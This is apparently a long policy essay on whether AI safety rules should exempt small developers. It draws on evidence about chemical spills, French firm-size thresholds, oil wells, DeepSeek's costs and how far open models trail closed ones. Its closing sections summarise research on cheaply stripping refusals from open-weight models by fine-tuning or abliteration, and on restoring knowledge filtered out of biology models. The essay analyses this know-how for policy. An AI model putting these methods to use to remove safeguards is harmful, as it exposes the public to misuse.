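Alberini and Austin's 1998 paper examined chemical spills that American companies reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1995. Some states had strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste, while others used a negligence rule. Small firms seemed to cause a disproportionate number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills in states with strict liability. For halogenated solvents, which are used for tasks such as degreasing metal, the liability rule made no detectable difference.

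A 1999 paper on injuries from spills seemed at first to show that small plants were more dangerous. Other things being equal, a state with 10% more manufacturing plants of up to 20 employees had about 16% more injuries, while a state with 10% more plants above that size had about 6% fewer.

However, states with bad spill records were more likely to adopt strict liability, which distorted the comparison. When Alberini and Austin allowed for this, neither the number of small plants nor the number of bigger plants had a statistically significant effect, and the estimate for bigger plants was now the higher of the two. They then analysed the two groups of states separately. Under strict liability, a 10% increase in the number of small plants was associated with about 13% more injuries, and the number of bigger plants made no detectable difference. Under negligence rules, a 10% increase in the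 number of bigger plants was associated with about 18% more injuries, and the number of small plants had no significant effect.

The contrast fits Shavell's point that a negligence rule gives firms with few assets a stronger incentive to be careful. But it is weak evidence about individual firms because the data include the number of plants in each state but not which plants caused the spills. Bigger plants may also handle more chemicals.

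Doshi, Dowell and Toffel followed thousands of American sites after the Environmental Protection Agency made them publish their emissions of additional toxic chemicals. Smaller sites improved faster than larger ones. A small site can belong to a large corporation, so this finding isn't quite about small companies, but it suggests that being small doesn't prevent a plant from responding quickly to outside pressure.

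Research on exempting small firms from environmental law also shows why the number of firms is a poor guide to the amount of harm. The American Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up hazardous-waste sites they contributed to. RAND's *Releasing Small Firms from Superfund Liability* estimated that between 44% and 63% of the firms that had produced or transported the waste at such sites had $3 million or less in annual revenue. Exempting these firms would probably waive a smaller share of the cleanup costs, because bigger firms, according to the report, were expected to have contributed more waste.

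### Staying below the line

A size exemption can also change which companies are small. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, report its employment contracts to the government every month, and accept greater liability for workplace accidents, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 to study how employers responded.

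They found an unusually large number of manufacturing firms with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, a pattern economists call bunching. There were fewer firms than expected from 50 to about 58 employees, after which the usual pattern resumed at a slightly lower level. Firms with exactly 49 employees were also reluctant to grow: 12% of them had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

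Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main estimate, which assumed that French wages could not fully adjust, the total cost to the economy was about 3.4% of GDP. With fully flexible wages, it was 1.3%. Neither figure includes the benefit of preventing accidents. An employer that stops at 49 employees also avoids having a health and safety committee, so the threshold can leave workers with less protection than if the firm had grown.

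Some owners may have split their businesses into several companies to stay below 50 employees. The drop in the number of companies at 50 was smaller when Garicano and colleagues combined subsidiaries into corporate groups. But it also appeared among independent firms, so splitting can't explain all of it.

A $500 million revenue threshold would probably cause less bunching among AI developers. If crossing it cost a developer $5 million a year, and the developer kept 20 cents of each additional dollar as profit, it would need $25 million in extra revenue to cover the cost. Only a company expecting revenue between $500 million and $525 million would gain by holding back, and a fast-growing developer could pass through that range in weeks. A headcount threshold is easier to stay under because a company can buy services instead of hiring, as Arcee did for its training data.

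### Giving the dangerous work to a smaller firm

In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making a pesticide called Kepone and hired a small company, Life Sciences Products, to make it instead. Two former Allied employees owned and ran the new company, which bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished pesticide back. Alberini and Austin recount that Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid. Allied was larger but not careful either, since it was also illegally discharging Kepone into the James River.

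Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for a similar pattern across American industry. They reasoned that companies had most to gain from moving hazardous work to small contractors when the potential damages were large and disease appeared many years after exposure, because a small contractor could disappear before anyone sued. They analysed the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when courts and legislatures changed the rules on liability. Especially large numbers of small firms entered industries where workers might later claim for illnesses caused by toxic substances.

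Their data do not show that big companies arranged all of this entry, and some small firms may have entered on their own because they saw an opportunity. In a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin concluded that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but had not necessarily grown in number.

Oil and gas provides more direct evidence, because records show who owned each well. In a 2026 working paper, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four American states from 1992 to 2023. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises their figures. About 8% of wells changed operator in a typical year, and the least valuable wells tended to go to smaller firms. Sealing a well usually costs $20,000 to $180,000. Five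 years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than wells that had not changed hands. Those that large firms sold to small ones were roughly 9 points less likely to be properly sealed than wells that large firms kept.

Not all of these sales were attempts to avoid the bill. Small firms can have lower running costs, and wells sold to them were more likely to keep producing. Still, if large companies sell or subcontract their most hazardous work, small companies will have worse accident records even if they are no more careless. In that case, making the large companies keep the work might prevent more harm than inspecting the small ones.

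A size exemption gives large companies another reason to outsource work to smaller firms. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article published shortly before California's law passed, warns that large buyers can outsource a regulated activity to exempt firms, and argues that a frontier model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". California's rule on affiliates prevents a corporation from using its own subsidiary this way, but the corporation could still buy a model from an independent laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue, which would owe only the basic duties.

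### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI startup with few assets has the same reason to skip an expensive precaution as a small driller, and a large developer can pass work to a contractor as Allied did. But Shavell's argument is about assets, which AI laws rarely measure on their own. Safe Superintelligence has few employees, but until it spends the billions it has raised, it has much more to lose in court than most companies with thousands.

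Differences in wealth also matter less when the potential harm is very large. Suppose a $20 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%, preventing $100 million of expected harm. A company with $1 billion in assets would save only $10 million in expected liability, so it would skip the precaution, as the startup would. California's law addresses catastrophes that can begin at $1 billion in property damage, so a company 200 times as rich as a startup with $5 million could still be unable to pay for one.

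The argument also assumes that someone can hold the developer responsible. If a criminal uses an AI model to plan a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model it was, or may be unable to prove that its developer was at fault. If the developer had only a 10% chance of having to pay for the $100 million accident, the precaution would save even the billion-dollar firm just $0.1 million, a fifth of its cost, so neither firm would take it.

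A small firm's mistakes can also spread further in AI than in oil or chemicals. A driller with five wells can abandon at most five, so its size reliably limits the total harm it can do. Size is a much less reliable limit for an AI developer, because even one with five employees can publish an open-weight model that millions of people copy, and it can't recall the copies if it later finds a fault.

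Insurance worked well in Texas but would be harder to apply to AI developers. Texas insurers could check a driller's finances and safety record, and they knew roughly what it cost to seal a well. An insurer of AI developers would have few past catastrophes to estimate a premium from, and would struggle to judge whether an AI system's safeguards worked. Shavell's model implies that under those conditions, compulsory insurance could make developers less careful.

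## Can a small company build a model close to the frontier?

A company with a few hundred employees and almost no revenue can build a model that trails the best by a few months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has done it more than once. But its rich founder paid for the work, and the other small teams aiming for the frontier have mostly raised huge sums from investors. Arcee tried with 30 employees and less than $50 million, and its Trinity model was capable but not at the frontier.

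### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, started DeepSeek in 2023. In December 2024 the company released V3, an open-weight model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 cost only $5.576 million.

DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying the GPU-hours it used by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one hour of running a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and turning it into a useful assistant took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

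The number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is believable. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so the usual rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates the same. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that training a model like V3 should take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, slightly less than DeepSeek reported.

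However, the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments with possible designs. It is also based on renting the chips, but DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 GPUs. If each GPU cost $30,000, buying that many would cost about $61 million.

DeepSeek made R1 in January 2025 by training V3 to reason through problems step by step. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, put the cost of this extra training at $294,000. V3 itself had cost roughly $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent about $530,000 on the same stage of its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues listed R1 among the frontier models of March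 2025, and by that September people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from one website.

Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90% of a model's development cost comes before the final training run. At 90%, V3 would have cost about $56 million. Appenzeller and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, and they use the estimate to argue against regulating developers by training cost.

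Developers' own accounts show that choosing training settings can take a lot of computing. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, reports that the team ran four versions at once to choose a single setting for one stage of training. Each version used 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Together they took about 37,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, and a developer makes many such choices.

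### The hedge fund behind DeepSeek

Liang could pay for those experiments because he owns most of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade shares. He began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, two years before he started DeepSeek, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025). Liang has said High-Flyer's research budget paid for DeepSeek's work.

By January 2026, High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion). Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* quotes an investment director who estimated that the fund's 2025 revenue could have exceeded $700 million, assuming typical fees. According to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, DeepSeek's revenue was about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all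 of 2025. DeepSeek's 2025 revenue was therefore about $7 million, perhaps a hundredth of High-Flyer's.

Advanced chips were harder to get, because the United States restricts their export to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on these chips.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimates from its results on reasoning tests that it is about three to six months behind the best models. The paper's author list names about 270 researchers and engineers, ten of whom had left, and nearly 50 people in business and compliance. This suggests a company of about 300 people,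 though an author list is only a rough guide to headcount.

Since then, DeepSeek has become much larger. In June 2026 it raised more than $7 billion, its first outside funding (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion), according to the Chinese financial news article *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元* (金融界, 2026). Apart from a state investment fund, the outside investors received no voting rights. In October the company raised nearly $16 billion more, some of it from state-backed institutions (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*).

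DeepSeek is also hiring quickly. In June it announced that it would at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). In September the head of one team advertised about 150 openings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). That month the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion (The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*). DeepSeek built V3, R1 and V4 when it was smaller, before this money arrived.

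### How other developers compare

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives scores for 10 developers, along with Epoch's estimates of training compute where available. Most scores are uncertain by several points. An asterisk marks compute estimates that Epoch calls speculative, and the true figures could be very different.

| Developer | Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) | Score |
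|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 2.3 × 10^24* | 121 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | No estimate | 152 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
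| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26* | 147 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25* | 150 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25* | 145 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No estimate | 157 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | No estimate | 155 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | No estimate | 156 |
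| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | No estimate | 159 |

Mistral, a French company, was about a year old when it released Mixtral 8x22B. The model scored almost as high as GPT-4 had 13 months earlier, using an estimated one-ninth or so of the compute. DeepSeek's V3.2 came within a point of OpenAI's o3, which was about eight months older. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 had six months earlier, although xAI may have used more than 80 times as much compute.

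None of these younger companies had the best model, however. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 152, OpenAI already had a model that scored 158.

Figures for staff and money are patchier, and they don't all describe the same date:

| Developer | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Arcee, when it trained Trinity | 30 | Just under $50 million raised |
| Safe Superintelligence, August 2026 | Just over 50 | $7 billion raised; no product |
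| DeepSeek, before June 2026 | About 300, estimated from an author list | About $7 million in revenue in 2025; research paid for by High-Flyer |
| Meta, 2024 | About 74,000 | $165 billion in revenue |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2024 | About 183,000 | $350 billion in revenue |

Most Meta and Alphabet employees don't work on training models, so the companies differ much less in the number of people building AI than the table suggests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026. That was about 65 times DeepSeek's annualized revenue in September.

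Safe Superintelligence has raised enough money to try to reach the frontier with 50 people, but it has not released a model, so it doesn't yet show that a company that small can succeed. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, also raised enough to try, taking in about $2 billion in July 2025, before it had released a product.

Midjourney needed far fewer people. Its website listed 11 full-time staff in 2022, when its image generator was one of the best known in the world. But an image generator can't write software or explain how to carry out an experiment, so Midjourney's size is weak evidence of how many people it takes to build a general-purpose model.

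### Why a developer needs so few people

The main input to training is computing power, which a company can rent. Doubling the length of a training run doubles the GPU bill but doesn't require twice as many researchers. Training V4-Pro on the same chips as V3, with the same efficiency, would have taken about 8 million GPU-hours, or about $16 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That hourly price is still realistic in 2026. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) uses the same rate for its own GPUs and describes it as close to the year's median.

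Investors are willing to give large sums to small groups of researchers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has raised about $140 million per employee. At V3's price and efficiency, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million, so the company could in theory pay for about 40 such runs. In practice, it would have to spend much of the money on experiments and salaries.

Developers also learn from one another's published work. V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Training it took 30.8 million GPU-hours, also about 11 times as many as V3 took, yet *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges its performance to be comparable to V3's or worse. DeepSeek described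 V3's design in detail, so other developers could copy it. DeepSeek in turn trained V4 with Muon, a method that other researchers had published in 2024.

As methods improve, reaching a given score takes less compute. Mixtral and GPT-4 are one example. Another is Moonshot's September 2025 version of Kimi K2, which scored 141 with an estimated 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142 with an estimated 11 times as much compute. These pairs exaggerate the average rate of progress, because they compare models that used unusually little compute with models that used a lot.

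DeepSeek's own models give a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's score rose by 13 points between V3 and V3.2, a year apart, while its estimated training compute rose by only 27%. Part of the gain came from teaching the model to reason at length before answering. This uses more compute per answer, so some of the compute moved from training to use.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can give it abilities that would have been expensive to develop from scratch. DeepSeek used reasoning examples from R1's line of models to improve Meta's Llama 70B. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run, on about a million examples, probably cost less than $1,000. That may be too low, because if each example was 5,000 tokens long, the run would have cost about $3,500 at V3's price and efficiency. Either way, the run was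 cheap only because Meta had already trained Llama and DeepSeek had already built the models that produced the examples. Appenzeller and Perault put the two companies' combined research and development costs closer to $1 billion.

Distillation is therefore more useful for catching up than for leading, since somebody has to build the stronger model first. A developer can also distill its own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them all into one model.

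### AI systems that do the engineering

A small company can now hand some of its research and programming to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement*, people directed agents through a month of research on a "virtual cell", a computer model of a living cell. The project cost $7,703, including $4,040 for GPU time and $3,339 for the DeepSeek models that ran many of the agents. The total evidently doesn't include the salaries of the people who directed the work.

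A month's work by an experienced engineer would cost more than the $3,339, so agents could let a team of 30 do work that once needed many more people. But the project is weak evidence about frontier models, because it used only about 2,000 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of what V3 needed. Large developers also have agents, and some of theirs are better than any a small company can buy, because the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, according to Epoch AI.

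### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the younger developers in the table publish their weights, so the gap between open and closed models gives some idea of how close they are to the frontier. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent time when the best closed model was not clearly better. On average, that was four months earlier. Its earlier measurement, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

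The four-month estimate depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled the test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's actual score had to be higher, the average gap would be six months.

The true gap may be even longer. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, though it calls its data imperfect.

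Open models are also further behind in some dangerous abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In August, the British government's AI institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

When the best models are improving fast, even a gap of a few months can mean a big difference in ability. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Still, a model can be useful without being the best. In August, Cloutier and colleagues judged that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the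 coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

These measurements concern openness rather than company size. Large companies such as Alibaba and Google also publish weights, and a small company could keep its best model closed. But the open models that came closest to the frontier in 2026 were mostly from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are all much smaller than Google or Meta.

### Does "small" just mean few employees?

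A sceptic could reply that none of these companies is small in a way that matters, because building a frontier model still costs billions of dollars. At V3's price and efficiency, a training run of the size Epoch speculatively estimates for Grok 4 would cost about $850 million. If the final run were only a tenth of the total cost, the whole project would cost more than $8 billion. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

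DeepSeek's recent behaviour supports the sceptic. It came close to the frontier on High-Flyer's money, but has now raised about $23 billion. The investors include Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) describes computing power as the central priority of DeepSeek's second round and reports that the company is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. It also cites an analyst who expects most leading Chinese models to grow to between 5 trillion and 8 trillion parameters in 2027, compared with V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion.

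The objection is right about the very best models, but a developer a few months behind can spend much less. Renting the compute for V4-Pro's final training run would have cost about $16 million, around a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. DeepSeek had so little revenue in 2025 that it would have looked like a minor software company, but its sales didn't reflect High-Flyer's fees or Liang's chips. The cases show that headcount and revenue are bad indicators of which companies are rich, not that a poor company can get close to the frontier.

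### Companies with few people and little money

Most small companies don't have a hedge fund to finance them. A startup with $5 million to spend on computing could afford 2.5 million GPU-hours, almost as many as V3 took, if it put everything into one perfect training run. But if it had to spend 90% on experiments first, it would have only 250,000 GPU-hours left, enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at V3's efficiency. Google used 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Gemma 2 9B, a small model that scored 120 in June 2024. The startup could do better with today's methods, but it would still be far from the frontier.

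A team with somewhat more money can train a respectable model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the training cost of Olmo 3.1, a model with 32 billion parameters, at about $2.75 million. Arcee paid $20 million to train Trinity, about 3.6 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, though Trinity took half as much compute as V3. The two figures probably don't cover the same expenses, but Arcee's may be closer to what a company without its own chips should expect to pay.

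Limited money delays these companies more than it permanently stops them. At V3's price and efficiency, GPT-4's training run would have cost about $35 million. Training Mixtral, which came 13 months later and was almost as capable, would have cost about $4 million. If costs keep falling, a company that can't afford to build a dangerous model today may be able to afford an equally capable one in a year or two. It may not have to wait that long if another developer publishes the weights of a model it can modify.

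## What can a small team do by modifying someone else's open model?

A small team, or one person working alone, can stop an open-weight model from refusing harmful requests, often for less than $500. There is much less evidence that such a team can give a model dangerous abilities it lacked. Most of a modified model's abilities therefore come from the company that trained it, while the modifier decides which safeguards remain. The modifier's headcount and revenue are poor predictors of the model's abilities and safeguards.

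### One company pays, another decides

DeepSeek needed about 300 people to build V4-Pro, but a three-person company can download the finished model and have nearly all of its abilities the same day. The company can rent the powerful server needed to run a model that large.

The three-person company also takes control of the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, block customers and withdraw the model. As the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Whoever runs it can also leave out any separate filter the developer supplied. The remaining safeguards are in the weights, which may have been trained to refuse certain requests and, in some models, lack some dangerous knowledge.

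### The cost of removing refusals

Early experiments suggested that removing a model's safety training was cheap. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Another team did something similar with about 100 examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, in which ten harmful examples were enough to compromise its safeguards, for less than $0.20.

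Newer models have not proved much harder to change. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that researchers evaluating Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of early 2026, removed its protections in a $500 fine-tuning experiment. Another method, abliteration, needs no training because it directly edits the weights to remove the model's ability to refuse. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that a free tool can do this automatically in as little as a few minutes. It quotes a security executive as saying a $400 laptop is enough, presumably for a small model.

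Sokhansanj (2025) measured the effect of such changes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* by giving 50 unsafe prompts, on topics such as election disinformation and criminal instructions, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. Partial answers counted as compliance, so the figures measure how often the models refused, not how useful their answers were.

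A company can also weaken safeguards by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate threat, citing earlier evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model less safe. A small firm that trains a model on its own customer-service conversations could sell a less safe product without knowing it, and so could a large firm if it didn't repeat the safety tests afterwards.

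### Why the base model matters

Dombrowski and colleagues estimated how dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. They multiplied its accuracy on questions about weapons-related knowledge by the share of harmful requests it complied with. Suppose a strong model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of harmful requests, for a score of 7%. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 90%, the score rises to 63%. The same change in compliance would raise the score of a weaker model that answers 30% correctly from 3% to 27%.

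They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. One way they removed the safeguards was to fine-tune the models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The score rose more for larger models. Sokhansanj found that compliance did not depend on size, since some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. These findings are compatible because small and large models without safeguards may answer equally often, but the large ones have more knowledge.

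The knowledge questions were harmless and multiple-choice, so a high score does not prove that a model could help someone build a weapon. The scores do suggest that the choice of base model matters more than how much the modifier spends.

### Adding abilities the model lacked

The most thorough attempt to make an open model more dangerous came from its own developer, OpenAI. Before OpenAI released the open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They used OpenAI's own training methods and assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget.

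Wallace and colleagues easily removed the model's refusals. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability. On a biology test with written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the modified model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though it had been trained on that task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lost refusals and to web browsing.

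Extra training barely helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had not refused any of the test tasks. The score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and the retrained model failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints. Many of its failures had little to do with hacking. For example, it managed its time badly and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

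The modified model remained less capable overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the modified gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either.

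The result calls for some caution because OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release. But the test was much more demanding than the usual check of only the released version. If OpenAI's own researchers added so little ability, a five-person startup would probably add less. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with better data or tools might get further, and that they did not try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

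The result is also more than a year old, and open models have improved a lot since then. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scores higher than o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An attacker who starts with a better model doesn't need to improve it as much. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, failed to block offensive cyber operations, according to Forkast (2026). Moonshot planned to release the weights four days later. Someone who wanted to misuse that model might not have needed to modify it.

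### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can remove refusals so cheaply because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The filtering did not reduce the models' unrelated abilities. When they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

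*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run of this length would still cost only about $50, if the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt or let the model search for it. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the missing information.

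Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins. A small team can easily work with these models because they are much smaller than the leading chatbots and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins in the data. Leaving out the viral proteins made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, worse at predicting viral sequences and the effects of mutations in them, but hardly changed its performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning it on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most $79 of computing, and restoring the smaller models cost less.

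These experiments are good evidence that a small team can give a published model an ability it lacked. However, the fine-tuning only brought the model up to the level it would have reached without the filter, and predicting a mutation's effect is very far from making a virus.

The evidence from Evo 2, an open model of DNA, is less complete. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo this. Training on 110 sequences from harmful human viruses partly restored the abilities of concern, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. But Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if those genomes had been included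 from the start. GovAI adds that this kind of work has historically taken time and skill, which a small team may lack. AI agents can now do some of the engineering.

### How many modified models are in circulation?

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. The company searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of those accounts produced only one. After the free abliteration tool appeared in November 2025, output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the uploads and did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

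About 41% of the models had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models that size can run on a laptop but are far less capable than V4-Pro. A government would therefore worry more about other models than about the ones individuals modify most.

Sokhansanj's earlier count, which ended in September 2025, found 8,608 relevant model pages with 43.1 million downloads. Most of the publishers appeared to be individuals or small teams, judging by their names. The download figure overstates the number of users, because someone who runs a model on three computers may download it three times. The total is also not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

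Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, report a larger number, 11,598, but this total is a poor measure of what modifiers have done because it includes models that never had safeguards to remove. The most downloaded of these, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral itself published without any moderation.

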